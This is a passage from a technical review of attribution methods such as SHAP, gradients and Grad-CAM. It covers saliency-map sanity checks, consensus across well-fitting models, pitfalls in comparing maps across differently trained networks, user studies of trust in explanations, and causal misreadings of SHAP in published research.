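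According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods passed both tests fully. For an MNIST image of a zero, most methods gave similar-looking maps for a properly trained network and for one trained on random labels. Numerical scores sometimes distinguished maps that looked much the same. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, lists guided backpropagation among the methods whose maps did not depend on the network's weights. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

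Later work found that the result depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses pictures with more than one object and trains one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, so the correct maps for the two networks differ. Both guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient highlighted the object that determined the network's answer, and their maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation therefore passed this test, although it had failed the original one. In an ordinary photograph with one object, a correct map and a map that only follows the outlines may highlight the same place, so a similar map from a random network doesn't prove that the trained network's map is wrong.

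Passing the test doesn't prove much either. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) reports that all the methods it compares pass a full randomization on a simple synthetic dataset. A method passes if its maps change with the weights, but they can change in ways that have nothing to do with what the network uses. For example, a program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and returned a map of random numbers would pass, because its maps would change completely whenever the weights did. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) goes too far in taking the low similarity after randomization to suggest that its maps show "indeed what the model sees".

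These limits matter less when the aim is to measure how much agreement is unrelated to faithfulness. Suppose the maps of two trained networks have an average correlation of 0.80. If the maps of a trained and a randomized network have a correlation of 0.75 on the same images, the image and the method would produce almost as much agreement anyway. If that second correlation is only 0.10, most of the agreement between the trained networks must come from something they learned.

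A fully random network will usually give too low a figure, because it lacks the pretraining and the shortcuts that trained networks may share. To account for pretraining, one can keep the pretrained weights and randomize only what came later. In the authenticity study, this would mean comparing the ten trained heads with untrained heads on the same frozen network. Re Depaolini and Hasson did not run such checks, so it is unclear how much of the 0.99 would remain. The pair of networks trained on shapes and digits offers another comparison, because both are fully trained and see the same images, but faithful maps of them should differ.

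Marginal SHAP will usually pass the parameter test because its values are computed from the model's outputs, which change when the weights are randomized. But new weights don't change a feature's distance from its average, so in a linear model a pixel at its average value gets zero attribution both before and after randomization. Comparing only the sizes of the attributions, without their signs, makes this similarity more prominent.

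### What consensus across good models can support

A more careful way to use agreement is to compare all the good models, called a Rashomon set, which contains every model of a chosen kind whose error on the data is below a chosen limit. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) keeps only the statements about attributions on which all the models in the set agree. It reports that x1 is more important than x3 if every model gives x1 a larger attribution, and it leaves x1 and x2 unranked if the models disagree about them. The result is a partial order instead of a complete ranking.

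They illustrate the problem with 1,000 simulated examples of a function whose form they know:

f = −8·cos(x1 − x2)·cos(x1 + x2) + 1.5·x3.

A fourth feature, x4, has no effect. Swapping x1 and x2 leaves the function unchanged, so at an input where the two are equal, neither should outrank the other. Laberge and colleagues trained five neural networks, all with small errors, and computed SHAP values at such an input. All five ranked x1 and x2 above x3, and x3 above x4. Four ranked x2 above x1, and one ranked them in the reverse order.

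Averaging the five networks gives attributions of 4.65 for x2 and 3.90 for x1, which suggests a difference that isn't in the true function. Averaging the ranks suggests the same difference, and a consensus score of 0.87 for both features makes the order look reliable. But the one network without this order had the second-lowest error of the five. Keeping only the statements that hold for all five networks removes the false one about x1 and x2 and preserves the true ones about x3 and x4.

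Agreement among five networks is weak evidence about all good networks. If a statement is false for 20 per cent of the good networks, it will still hold for all of five chosen at random 33 per cent of the time. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it is false for fewer than 5 per cent requires 59 randomly chosen networks, all in agreement. Laberge and colleagues analyse the whole set of good models instead of sampling, but their method covers only additive regression, kernel ridge regression and random forests. Researchers can only sample deep networks, and a sample drawn from a single architecture covers only a narrow range of them.

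The result also depends on which models the user includes in the set. A higher error limit admits more models, and each new model can remove statements from the consensus but never add any. A consensus among additive models may disappear if the set also includes networks.

Within these limits, consensus supports claims about what the data allow. If x3 gets more credit than x4 in every model that fits well, the finding isn't an accident of one training run, and a scientist can use it to learn which measurements carry information. Whether models agree also depends on the attribution method. When x2 is a copy of x1, models don't agree under marginal SHAP about which is more important, which correctly reflects that the data can't determine this. Under conditional SHAP, they all agree that the two are equally important.

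Agreement between models adds little when someone has to explain one deployed model. If a statement holds for the attributions of every good model, it also holds for the deployed one, but computing that model's attribution would have shown this anyway. If the other models' attributions differ from the deployed model's, the deployed model's may still be correct. If a bank had deployed the network whose attribution differed from the others, and explained its decisions with the average of the five, it would have told customers that x2 mattered most even though the SHAP values for its own network ranked x1 first.

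## Comparing maps across models trained in different ways

Researchers also compare attribution maps from models trained by different methods, such as an ordinary image classifier and one trained to resist tampering. Differences between the maps do not establish that the models rely on different features, because attributions also depend on properties such as the scale of a model's output. Training can change that scale without changing which features the model uses.

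### Output scale and normalization

Suppose two lenders each use a model to score applicants and accept those who score above zero. The first lender's model is f = 2·x1 + x2 and the second's is f′ = 4·x1 + 2·x2. Since f′ is always twice f, the lenders make the same decision about everyone. At (1,1), with the baseline (0,0), the SHAP values are (2, 1) for f and (4, 2) for f′, and each model's gradient equals its SHAP values. Someone comparing the raw attributions might think the second lender gives more weight to both features.

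Dividing each attribution by its total gives (2/3, 1/3) for both models. This removes the difference in scale but hides a difference in confidence. If the outputs are log-odds, f gives this applicant a 95.3 per cent chance of repaying and f′ gives 99.8 per cent.

If the attributions explain the probability instead of the log-odds, normalizing no longer makes them equal. The SHAP values are then 0.301 and 0.151 for f, and 0.299 and 0.198 for f′, so the share of x1 falls from 67 to 60 per cent. Gradients differ much more between the models. The slopes at (1,1) are 0.090 and 0.045 for f but only 0.010 and 0.005 for f′, because the probability under f′ has almost levelled off. The gradient map is therefore about nine times fainter for f′, the model with the larger coefficients. A training method that makes networks more confident could make every gradient map fainter in the same way.

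Min-max scaling, which sets the lowest value in a map to 0 and the highest to 1, lets a single pixel change how all the others look. If two models give three pixels the attributions (10, 2, 0) and (4, 2, 0), the middle pixel becomes 0.2 in one map and 0.5 in the other, although its attribution is 2 in both. Scaling also makes (0.002, 0.001, 0) look identical to (2, 1, 0), so a model that hardly responds to the image can appear to respond strongly. These problems affect both SHAP and gradient maps.

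### The choice of output

A classifier with several classes computes a score zk, called a logit, for each class k, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The probability of class k is exp(zk) divided by the sum of exp(zj) over all classes j. If we add the same function g(x) to every logit, each exponential is multiplied by exp(g(x)), which cancels in the division. The probabilities stay the same for every input, but by additivity each logit's attribution changes by the attribution of g.

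For example, let the logit for "cat" be x1 and the logit for "dog" be x2, and add 5·x3 to both. At (1,1,1), with a baseline of zeros, the attribution for the cat logit changes from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 5). Now x3 ranks first, although changing it never affects any probability. The cat logit's gradient changes in the same way.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2021) make this argument about gradient maps in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Since one can alter the gradients of the logits without changing any prediction, a clear pattern in them does not necessarily show how the network tells the classes apart. They suggest that the pattern may reflect an implicit model of what images of each class look like. The shift also affects SHAP, because SHAP is additive like the gradient.

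The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine g. Two training methods could leave a different g in the logits, which would appear in the maps as a difference between the models. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids this problem. In the example, the attribution for cat minus dog is (1, −1, 0) with or without g.

### Baselines, preprocessing and masked inputs

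Marginal SHAP often takes its baseline from the training data, so models trained on different data may get different baselines by default. Suppose two models are both f = 3·x, but x averages 0.2 in one training set and 0.6 in the other. At x = 0.5, the attribution is 3·(0.5 − 0.2) = 0.9 for the first model and 3·(0.5 − 0.6) = −0.3 for the second. The feature seems to raise one model's output and lower the other's, even though the models are identical. The gradient doesn't depend on a baseline and is 3 for both models.

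Preprocessing can change the baseline without anyone noticing. Many networks take pixel values between 0 and 1, while others first subtract an average and divide by a standard deviation. A baseline of zero is black in the first kind of network and roughly mid-grey in the second. A pixel of that grey would get zero attribution in the second kind but could get a nonzero attribution in the first, even if both networks computed the same function of the photograph. Choosing the baseline as a picture and passing it through each network's own preprocessing fixes this. Preprocessing also affects plain gradients by changing their units, since a slope per standard deviation differs from a slope per unit of brightness.

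Networks can also differ in how often they saw incomplete images during training. With a black baseline, SHAP gave the plain sky 6 points in the bird classifier that penalizes black corners. If another network has learned to ignore black patches by training on images that contain them, SHAP gives the same sky 0, although neither network uses the sky. The two networks can have identical gradients at the photograph, since a small change to the sky doesn't make it black. Integrated Gradients can still differ, because its path starts from the black image. Training on masked inputs remedies this problem for a single model, but training only one of two models this way can make their maps differ.

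### Resolution, layers and signs

Grad-CAM maps have the resolution of the layer they come from. Many image networks end in a 7×7 grid, which the software enlarges to 224×224 pixels, so each value covers a square of 32×32 pixels. A network with a finer final grid can produce a more detailed Grad-CAM map without using finer details of the image. SHAP doesn't require choosing a layer, but its maps depend on which image patches serve as players, so comparing two models requires using the same patches for both.

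Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, measured how much Grad-CAM maps changed when they slightly altered the input. On one vision transformer, the average change was 1.94 with their main software and 0.27 in a rerun with their own minimal version and a different target layer. A difference of this size between two networks could therefore come from the software and target layer alone.

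Some software also takes absolute values before scaling the map. Suppose three regions have attributions (3, 1, 0) in one model and (−3, 1, 0) in another. Both maps become (1, 1/3, 0), even though the first region is the strongest evidence for the class in one model and the strongest evidence against it in the other. This affects SHAP maps and signed gradient maps. Grad-CAM loses information differently, by discarding negative values.

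### Adversarial training and cleaner maps

Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input. For each training image, an algorithm searches for the change that most increases the network's error without changing any pixel's value by more than a limit ε. The network then trains on the altered image. The resulting networks tend to have sparser gradient maps, in which fewer pixels stand out.

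Two mechanisms could produce this. The first is a real change in what the network uses. In a linear model, an attacker who can move every pixel by ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If one pixel has a weight of 1, a thousand others each have a weight of 0.01, and ε is 0.1, the attacker can lower the score by 0.1 through the strong pixel and by 1 through the weak ones combined. Training against this attacker discourages the network from using many weak pixels, and their SHAP values would shrink along with their gradients.

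The other mechanism mainly affects gradients. The functions x and x + 0.01·sin(100x) never differ by more than 0.01, so their SHAP values differ by at most 0.02. But the slope of the first is always 1, while the slope of the second varies between 0 and 2. If an ordinary network has small ripples like these in every pixel, its gradient map will look noisy. Training that removes the ripples would make the map less noisy while hardly changing how much the output depends on any region.

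In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks, and adversarially trained networks with an added smoothing block. The block blurs the network's early feature maps, mixes their channels, and adds the result to the originals. They tested plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on three image datasets, using 1,000 images from each that all three networks classified correctly. They did not test SHAP and say it is unclear whether their findings extend to it. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

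| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy under attack | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Sparsity, gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Sparsity, Integrated Gradients | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Instability relative to output, gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Removal score, gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Removal score, Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

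Adversarial training made the maps sparser on every dataset. The effect was smallest on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where the sparsity of gradient maps rose only from 0.51 to 0.53. Training on ImageNette changed each pixel by at most 1/255, compared with 0.1 for the other two datasets. Adversarial training also made the maps change less when the researchers added random noise to the images, and smoothing reduced these changes further.

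Bhusal and colleagues emphasise that adversarial training involved a trade-off, because it made the maps less stable relative to the network's output. They make small changes to an image that leave the predicted class the same, then divide the relative change in the map by the change in the logits. Adversarial training is designed to make the output change less, so this ratio may rise even if the map is no less stable. They also calculate the relative change pixel by pixel, so a pixel that moves from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one that moves from 1 to 2, and a sparse map has many pixels close to zero. Some of the reported instability could therefore come from two known effects of adversarial training, smaller changes in output and sparser maps.

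They support the smoothing block with a calculation for a one-layer network f = H(w·x), where H is a curve applied to the weighted sum of the pixels. The gradient map is H′(w·x)·w, and they prove that it changes by at most

max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

when the image changes from x to x′. The map is thus stable when the curve bends little or the weights are small. But in this network every gradient map is a multiple of the same vector w, so only its overall strength can change. The calculation does not explain why the pattern in a deep network's map shifts from one image to the next.

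The removal scores are the only evidence about faithfulness, and they are mixed. They measure how much the model's output drops when the highest-ranked pixels are filled with noisy estimates from their neighbours, and a larger drop scores better. On the clothing images, Integrated Gradients maps became sparser with adversarial training and smoothing (0.77 to 0.82), but their removal score fell from 0.32 to 0.28. Where the score rose, the map may be better, or the network may react more strongly to filled-in pixels. Comparing each map with a random removal order on the same network would distinguish these explanations.

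So the cleaner maps may mean that the networks use fewer pixels, that the gradients contain less noise, or both. We can't tell from the experiment how much each contributes. SHAP maps of the same networks would help separate the two, because ripples affect SHAP maps little.

The researchers also asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from 1 to 5. The students saw maps of 20 images for all three networks, without being told which network each map came from.

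| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| I trust the classification, given the map | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58 per cent found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand, 27 per cent chose the adversarially trained network's and 15 per cent the ordinary network's. They praised the smoothed network's maps for matching the object. These answers measure plausibility, since the students had no way to check what the networks used. The students also gave the ordinary network lower trust ratings, although it is about ten percentage points more accurate on unaltered images in both of the study's datasets. The other two networks withstand attacks far better, but the students couldn't see this from the maps they were judging.

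### Standard and adversarially trained CLIP

CLIP is a network that converts images and captions into vectors, placing an image close to a caption that describes it. Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, studied whether an adversarially trained version is a better target for brain decoding. They trained a linear decoder to predict a photograph's vector from brain scans of people looking at it. They compared the standard CLIP encoder with four adversarially trained versions with the same architecture, two trained with a method called FARE and two with another called TeCoA.

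Decoding improved with all four versions. On the larger dataset, the decoder ranked the correct photograph first 20 per cent of the time with standard CLIP and 33 per cent with the best FARE version. To look for a reason for the improvement, Bok and colleagues used saliency maps. They covered a patch of the photograph, measured how much the similarity between the photograph's vector and the one decoded from the brain scan fell, and added up the results for patches of six sizes. This is a single-removal method rather than SHAP.

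They describe the agreement between the standard and adversarially trained maps as consistently low. The rank correlations averaged between 0.25 and 0.43 across versions and subjects, and varied widely from image to image. The overlap figures are harder to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance.

| Pixels compared | Average overlap with standard CLIP | Overlap of random pixels |
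|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.03 to 0.09 | 0.005 |
| Top 20% | 0.23 to 0.31 | 0.11 |

The overlap is low compared with identical maps but well above chance. Training the decoder twice on the same encoder, with different seeds, would show how much overlap to expect when the encoder has not changed.

Even a reliable difference between maps could have several causes. Each map reflects both the decoder and the encoder, and both change when the target changes. The encoders may also react differently to the covered patches, since adversarial training changes how a network responds to unusual inputs. KernelSHAP also hides patches, so its maps could differ for the same reason. Bok and colleagues saw examples in which the standard CLIP maps seemed to give more weight to backgrounds, but found no clear statistical evidence of this. They interpret the maps as showing that the models use the image differently,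 not as proof that standard CLIP relies on spurious features. Even this more modest interpretation needs to be tested with an intervention, such as replacing the backgrounds with other realistic ones and measuring how the similarity changes.

The maps did not become much sparser. On the sparsity index that Bhusal and colleagues used, one subject's maps averaged 0.233 for standard CLIP and between 0.236 and 0.265 for the four adversarially trained versions. Differences in concentration became clearer only when the researchers reduced the maps to a coarser grid. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, by contrast, the index for gradient maps rose from 0.49 to 0.68. We would expect this difference if adversarial training cleaned up gradients more than it changed the network's reliance on regions. However, the contrast is only suggestive, because the networks, tasks and training limits differ, and large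 patches make any map less sparse.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods on eight pretrained networks, using 1,000 photographs. The networks were ResNet-50, which is convolutional, a standard vision transformer, and six newer designs that change or partly replace the transformer's attention step. The methods included GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at random points between the image and a set of baselines. It is closer to Integrated Gradients than to KernelSHAP.

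One study ranked the attribution methods on each network by how often the brightest pixel in the map fell inside a box around the object. Across pairs of networks, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.35. Between ResNet-50 and one of the newest designs, EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.17. A method that does well on convolutional networks may therefore do badly on a transformer.

The box covers 59 per cent of the average photograph, so even a random pixel would usually land inside it. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured the share of each gradient or Grad-CAM map that fell within the object's exact outline, which encloses 18 per cent of the photograph on average.

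| Network | Grad-CAM, brightest pixel in box | Grad-CAM, share on object | VarGrad, share on object | GradientSHAP, brightest pixel in box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

In Grad-CAM maps, the transformer EfficientViT-B2 appears to rely much more on the background than ResNet-50 does, but VarGrad maps show almost no difference between them. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to Grad-CAM's assumptions. EfficientViT-B2 mixes information from the whole image into every position of its final grid, so a strong response at one position no longer means that the evidence came from there. The VarGrad and GradientSHAP results fit this explanation, but neither they nor the box can confirm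 it, because a faithful map of a network that did use the background should also get a low score.

Some differences come from the method's arithmetic. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, divides by a sum of derivatives that can come close to zero, so its map can change even when the network's use of the image does not. Small alterations to the image changed its maps little on ResNet-50, with a score of 0.19, but the average score on the standard vision transformer was 17.18. A few images dominate that average. In a rerun on 100 images, the median was about 2 and the worst image scored 523.

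GradientSHAP's maps also went through absolute values and min-max scaling, so the benchmark did not test whether the signs were right. This may have lowered its score on one of the faithfulness tests, which removes random sets of pixels and correlates the change in the output with the sum of their attributions. If two regions have attributions of 3 and −3, removing each one separately moves the output in opposite directions, but after taking absolute values both regions have the same attribution.

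That test did not rank the methods consistently on any scale. For each image, it removed 224 of the 50,176 pixels at a time, 20 times. Correlations computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the scores for individual images varied by almost exactly this much. The benchmark therefore offers little evidence about which method is most faithful on each architecture.

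Nishankar and colleagues also can't attribute the differences to architecture alone. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size, since the networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters. They used one published version of each network, and these versions may also differ in training data and in how often masked images appeared during training.

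### Comparing models to locate a shortcut

Differences between maps are more informative when the researcher introduces a specific difference in training and looks for its effect. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) do this in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. Their method, OSCAR, trains three networks of the same architecture to test whether one of them uses a sensitive attribute, such as sex, as a shortcut.

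In the experiment on face photographs, the test model learns to recognise blond hair from 10,000 images in which 99.5 per cent of the blond people are women and 99.5 per cent of the others are men. A baseline model learns the same task from a more balanced set, and an attribute model learns to predict gender. If the test model uses gender, its maps should resemble the attribute model's maps more than the shared task and images would explain.

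OSCAR divides every image into the same regions and ranks the regions within each image by their average attribution. A model's profile consists of each region's median rank over all test images. A partial correlation then measures how closely the test and attribute profiles agree after removing what the baseline profile can predict. For example, if both have a correlation of 0.6 with the baseline profile, the baseline alone would account for a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 between them. An observed correlation of 0.36 would therefore give a partial correlation of 0, and an observed correlation of 0.60 would give 0.375.

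Using ranks removes differences in scale, since doubling a model's attributions doesn't change their order. But it also removes information about strength, so a model that relies slightly on a region can have the same profile as one that relies on it heavily. A function shared by all the logits can still change the order of the regions.

With Grad-CAM maps for ResNet50 and a grid of 16-pixel squares, the partial correlation was 0.96 for faces and 0.91 for chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the attribute was sex. Brain scans for Alzheimer's disease gave 0.89. The high values are not surprising, because a hair classifier trained on such one-sided data is almost a gender classifier. Making the training data gradually more balanced was a better test. As the share of exceptions rose from 0.5 to 40 per cent, the partial correlation fell and accuracy for the worst-served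 group rose.

The networks' internal features were less informative. A simple classifier predicted gender from the test model's features with an AUROC of 0.982, but it also reached 0.972 using the more balanced model's features. Achara and colleagues point out that a network can encode an attribute without relying on it, so the features alone don't show that a model uses a shortcut.

OSCAR also shows how much each region adds to the partial correlation. For faces, the highlighted regions were mainly in the lower face when the shortcut was strong. To check these regions, Achara and colleagues reduced the weight of the shortcut regions inside the test model and raised that of the task-related regions. As a control, they moved the same weights to random places.

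| Model and images | Worst-group accuracy before | With the OSCAR map | With random maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, faces | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| InceptionV3, faces | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| ResNet50, X-rays | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| InceptionV3, X-rays | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The first row is strong evidence that the map located regions that mattered, although it doesn't show whether the gain came from suppressing the face or emphasising the hair. The other rows are weaker evidence. For InceptionV3 on faces, the result with the OSCAR map is only about one standard deviation above the average for random maps, and on X-rays the map slightly lowered the model's accuracy.

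The significance tests probably overstate significance, because they shuffle the regions as if each were a separate measurement. A grid of 16-pixel squares has 196 regions, but ResNet50's Grad-CAM maps contain only 49 values before enlargement, so neighbouring regions share most of their information. The method also requires images that line up, as cropped faces and registered brain scans do. Two models can highlight the same region for different reasons, and a correlation between their maps can't detect this.

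Achara and colleagues did not use SHAP, but it would fit their design. The regions could serve as the players, which would also avoid enlarging a coarse grid.

### A protocol for comparisons

A comparison between two training methods should distinguish a change in reliance on features from a change in scale, noise or the response to missing features. The following steps do this for SHAP, and most also apply to gradient maps.

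1. Explain the same output in both models. For a classifier, use the difference between the same two logits, which removes any function they share. Report the raw attributions alongside the normalized ones, and keep their signs.
2. Use the same test images, the same baseline and the same segmentation into patches. Choose the baseline as a picture and let each model apply its own preprocessing. Then repeat the comparison with a second baseline, since a difference that appears only with black patches may be a reaction to black patches.
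3. Train several copies with each method, changing only the seed. The maps from different methods should differ by more than the maps from copies of one method. To test this, reassign the copies to two equal groups in every possible way and see how often the groups differ as much as the real ones. Three copies per method allow only 10 distinct divisions, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.1. Four copies allow 35, which lowers it to 0.029, and five allow 126, which lowers it to 0.008.
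4. Compute maps for untrained networks with the same two architectures. If adding a smoothing block changes the maps of untrained networks as much as those of trained ones, the difference probably comes from the block rather than from what the networks learned.
5. Confirm any remaining difference with an intervention. If the maps suggest that only one model uses the background, replace the backgrounds with realistic ones from other photographs and measure the change in the chosen output of both models. Alter other regions of the same size as a control. The model that seemed to use the background should respond more strongly to the new backgrounds than the other model does, and the gap should be larger than the gap for the control regions.

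## How people read attributions and what published work concludes from them

Someone who only reads an attribution can't do most of these checks. A fraud reviewer or a radiologist sees one chart or map beside the model's output and has to decide how much to trust it. If readers could recognise a bad explanation, their trust should fall when they see one.

### Faulty maps in an age-guessing experiment

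Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to guess people's ages from photographs. Most participants also saw a neural network's guess, and some saw a saliency map with it. The maps came from Integrated Gradients rather than SHAP and did not show the attributions' signs.

The guesses always came from the same network, but the maps differed between groups. One group saw that network's own maps, which mostly highlighted the eyes and the lines of the face. Another group saw maps from a second network, which Chu and colleagues had trained on photographs with brighter backgrounds for older people. These maps often highlighted the background. Another group saw random blobs near the edge of the picture.

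| What participants saw | Average error in years | Rating of the explanations, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | |
| Network's guess | 8.4 | |
| Guess and the network's own map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Guess and the second network's map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Guess and a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

None of the maps significantly changed the error compared with showing the guess alone. Presenting the network as a teammate called Pat, with no map, also gave an error of 8.0. Participants rated the random blobs only 0.66 points lower than the genuine maps, but the survey question asked both whether the explanations were easy to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. A participant could give a high rating to a map that was easy to read but looked wrong.

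Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close each participant's answer was to the network's prediction. The faulty maps did not significantly lower trust. But the confidence interval for the random maps includes an increase in distance of up to 1.48 years, about 40 per cent of the average distance without a map, so a sizeable effect remains possible.

Participants also had a reason to disregard a bad map, because the guess beside it was often good. One wrote that the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features but the ages sound mostly correct". More worryingly, the faulty maps did not significantly lower trust even when the network's guess was poor. A map's appearance may affect people's stated trust more readily than their behaviour, since the students in the study of adversarially trained networks gave lower trust ratings to the network with the noisier maps.

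### Radiologists and wrong predictions

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) varied the amount of explanation instead of its quality. Six radiologists judged whether 36 lung nodules were malignant, with help from a model called Proto-Caps. For 12 nodules they saw only the model's malignancy rating. For another 12 they also saw its scores for properties that radiologists use, such as roundness and margin sharpness, and for the last 12 they saw the scores and example images. Gallée and colleagues chose the cases so that the model was wrong about half of them.

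When the model was right, the radiologists' diagnoses improved with more explanation. When it was wrong, their confidence in it tended to rise with more explanation. In those cases, scores alone made little difference to their accuracy, and their diagnoses were worst when they saw both scores and examples.

The six participants saw only six wrong predictions with each amount of explanation, so these comparisons rest on 36 judgements. The pattern could also have arisen because the nodules in one group were harder to judge.

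The explanations were not SHAP values or any other attribution. Proto-Caps computes its malignancy rating from stored examples like those it displays, so its explanations are closer to its computation than SHAP values usually are. More faithful explanations wouldn't necessarily have protected the radiologists from wrong predictions. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction shows how the model arrived at it, and a reader may take that as a reason to believe the prediction.

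### Eight versions of SHAP

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight value functions for SHAP on five datasets covering maternal health, credit, income and card fraud. The 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. For each case, they saw the model's score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four largest attributions with short sentences derived from them. They then decided whether the case was a risk, stated their confidence, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

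The table gives odds ratios for the participants' responses. For confidence and accuracy, 1 means no difference from seeing no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average across all the explanations. The deletion score measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain as features are removed. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

| Source of the unknown features' values | Deletion | Insertion | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
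|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Averages | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform random values | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Marginal SHAP | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Altered inputs that change the prediction | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
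| Examples with outputs in a chosen range | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

The standard metrics did not predict what participants found helpful. Explanations that used zeros had the best deletion score, and those that used examples with outputs in a chosen range had the best insertion score, but participants found these two versions the least clear. In an analysis of individual reviews, none of the metrics had a positive association with clarity or confidence. Participants were less confident when attributions were concentrated on fewer features. But the screen always showed four bars, so we can't conclude that a shorter chart would have lowered their confidence.

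Removal scores may measure faithfulness even if they don't predict clarity, since a faithful explanation can be confusing. The finding matters most to a company that uses these scores to choose a version of SHAP for its reviewers, because it has no reason to expect the reviewers to find the best-scoring version clearer.

Conditional SHAP, altered inputs and averages raised confidence the most, while no version significantly changed accuracy. Marginal SHAP had no clear effect on confidence either. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, which is excessive reliance on automated advice. The evidence for this is suggestive, because the accuracy estimates are imprecise. For conditional SHAP, the standard error implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.68 to 1.44 for the odds ratio. A reviewer who is right 80 per cent of the time without an explanation could therefore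 be right 73 to 85 per cent of the time with one.

The two versions that raised participants' confidence the most were also the least accurately estimated. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained networks to produce all the attributions quickly, and checked them against KernelSHAP run with many samples. The top-ranked feature matched 63 per cent of the time for conditional SHAP and 53 per cent for altered inputs, compared with 80 to 90 per cent for the others. The overlap may be a coincidence, but it makes it harder to credit the increase in confidence to how these versions are defined, as Oliveira e Silva and colleagues do.

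### From attribution to model, data and cause

Researchers also use SHAP to learn about customers, patients and diseases, and their conclusions often combine three inferences. Suppose an applicant's savings account has a positive attribution in a model that predicts repayment.

- From attribution to model: the model's output would be lower if she had no account.
- From model to data: people with savings accounts repay more often.
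- From data to cause: opening an account would make someone more likely to repay.

Each inference needs its own evidence. Suppose half of all borrowers have an account, and 90 per cent of them repay, compared with 70 per cent of the others. A model that uses only this feature predicts those two rates. The average prediction is 80 per cent, so the account's SHAP value for someone who has one is +10 percentage points. The inferences about the model and the data are correct here. But suppose repayment depends on having a steady job rather than an account, the lender doesn't record jobs, and people with steady jobs are more likely to open accounts. Opening an account would then raise an applicant's predicted chance of repaying by 20 points without changing her actual chance.

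Conclusions about the data drawn from a model can also be wrong. The COVID-19 classifiers relied partly on lettering that differed between two collections of X-rays, so a correct attribution to the letters would not help anyone recognize the disease in other hospitals.

Ordinary scientific wording makes it easy to read a claim about a model as a claim about cause. *Comparing risk factors in severe COVID-19 using machine learning* explains that SHAP values divide a model's prediction for one patient among its input features, then describes positive values as increasing risk and negative values as protective. This is reasonable if "risk" means the model's predicted risk relative to its average, but a doctor could easily take "protective" to mean that changing the feature would protect the patient. The data came from two randomized trials, but randomizing a treatment doesn't randomize traits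 such as age.

### SHAP in business research

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) measured how often business researchers treat an explanation of a model as evidence about the real outcome. They reviewed 181 papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME, 94 per cent of which used SHAP, and judged that 42.5 per cent made this error. One paper, for example, took SHAP values to show which smartphone features customers prefer. The share was 16.1 per cent among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54 per cent among the other 125.

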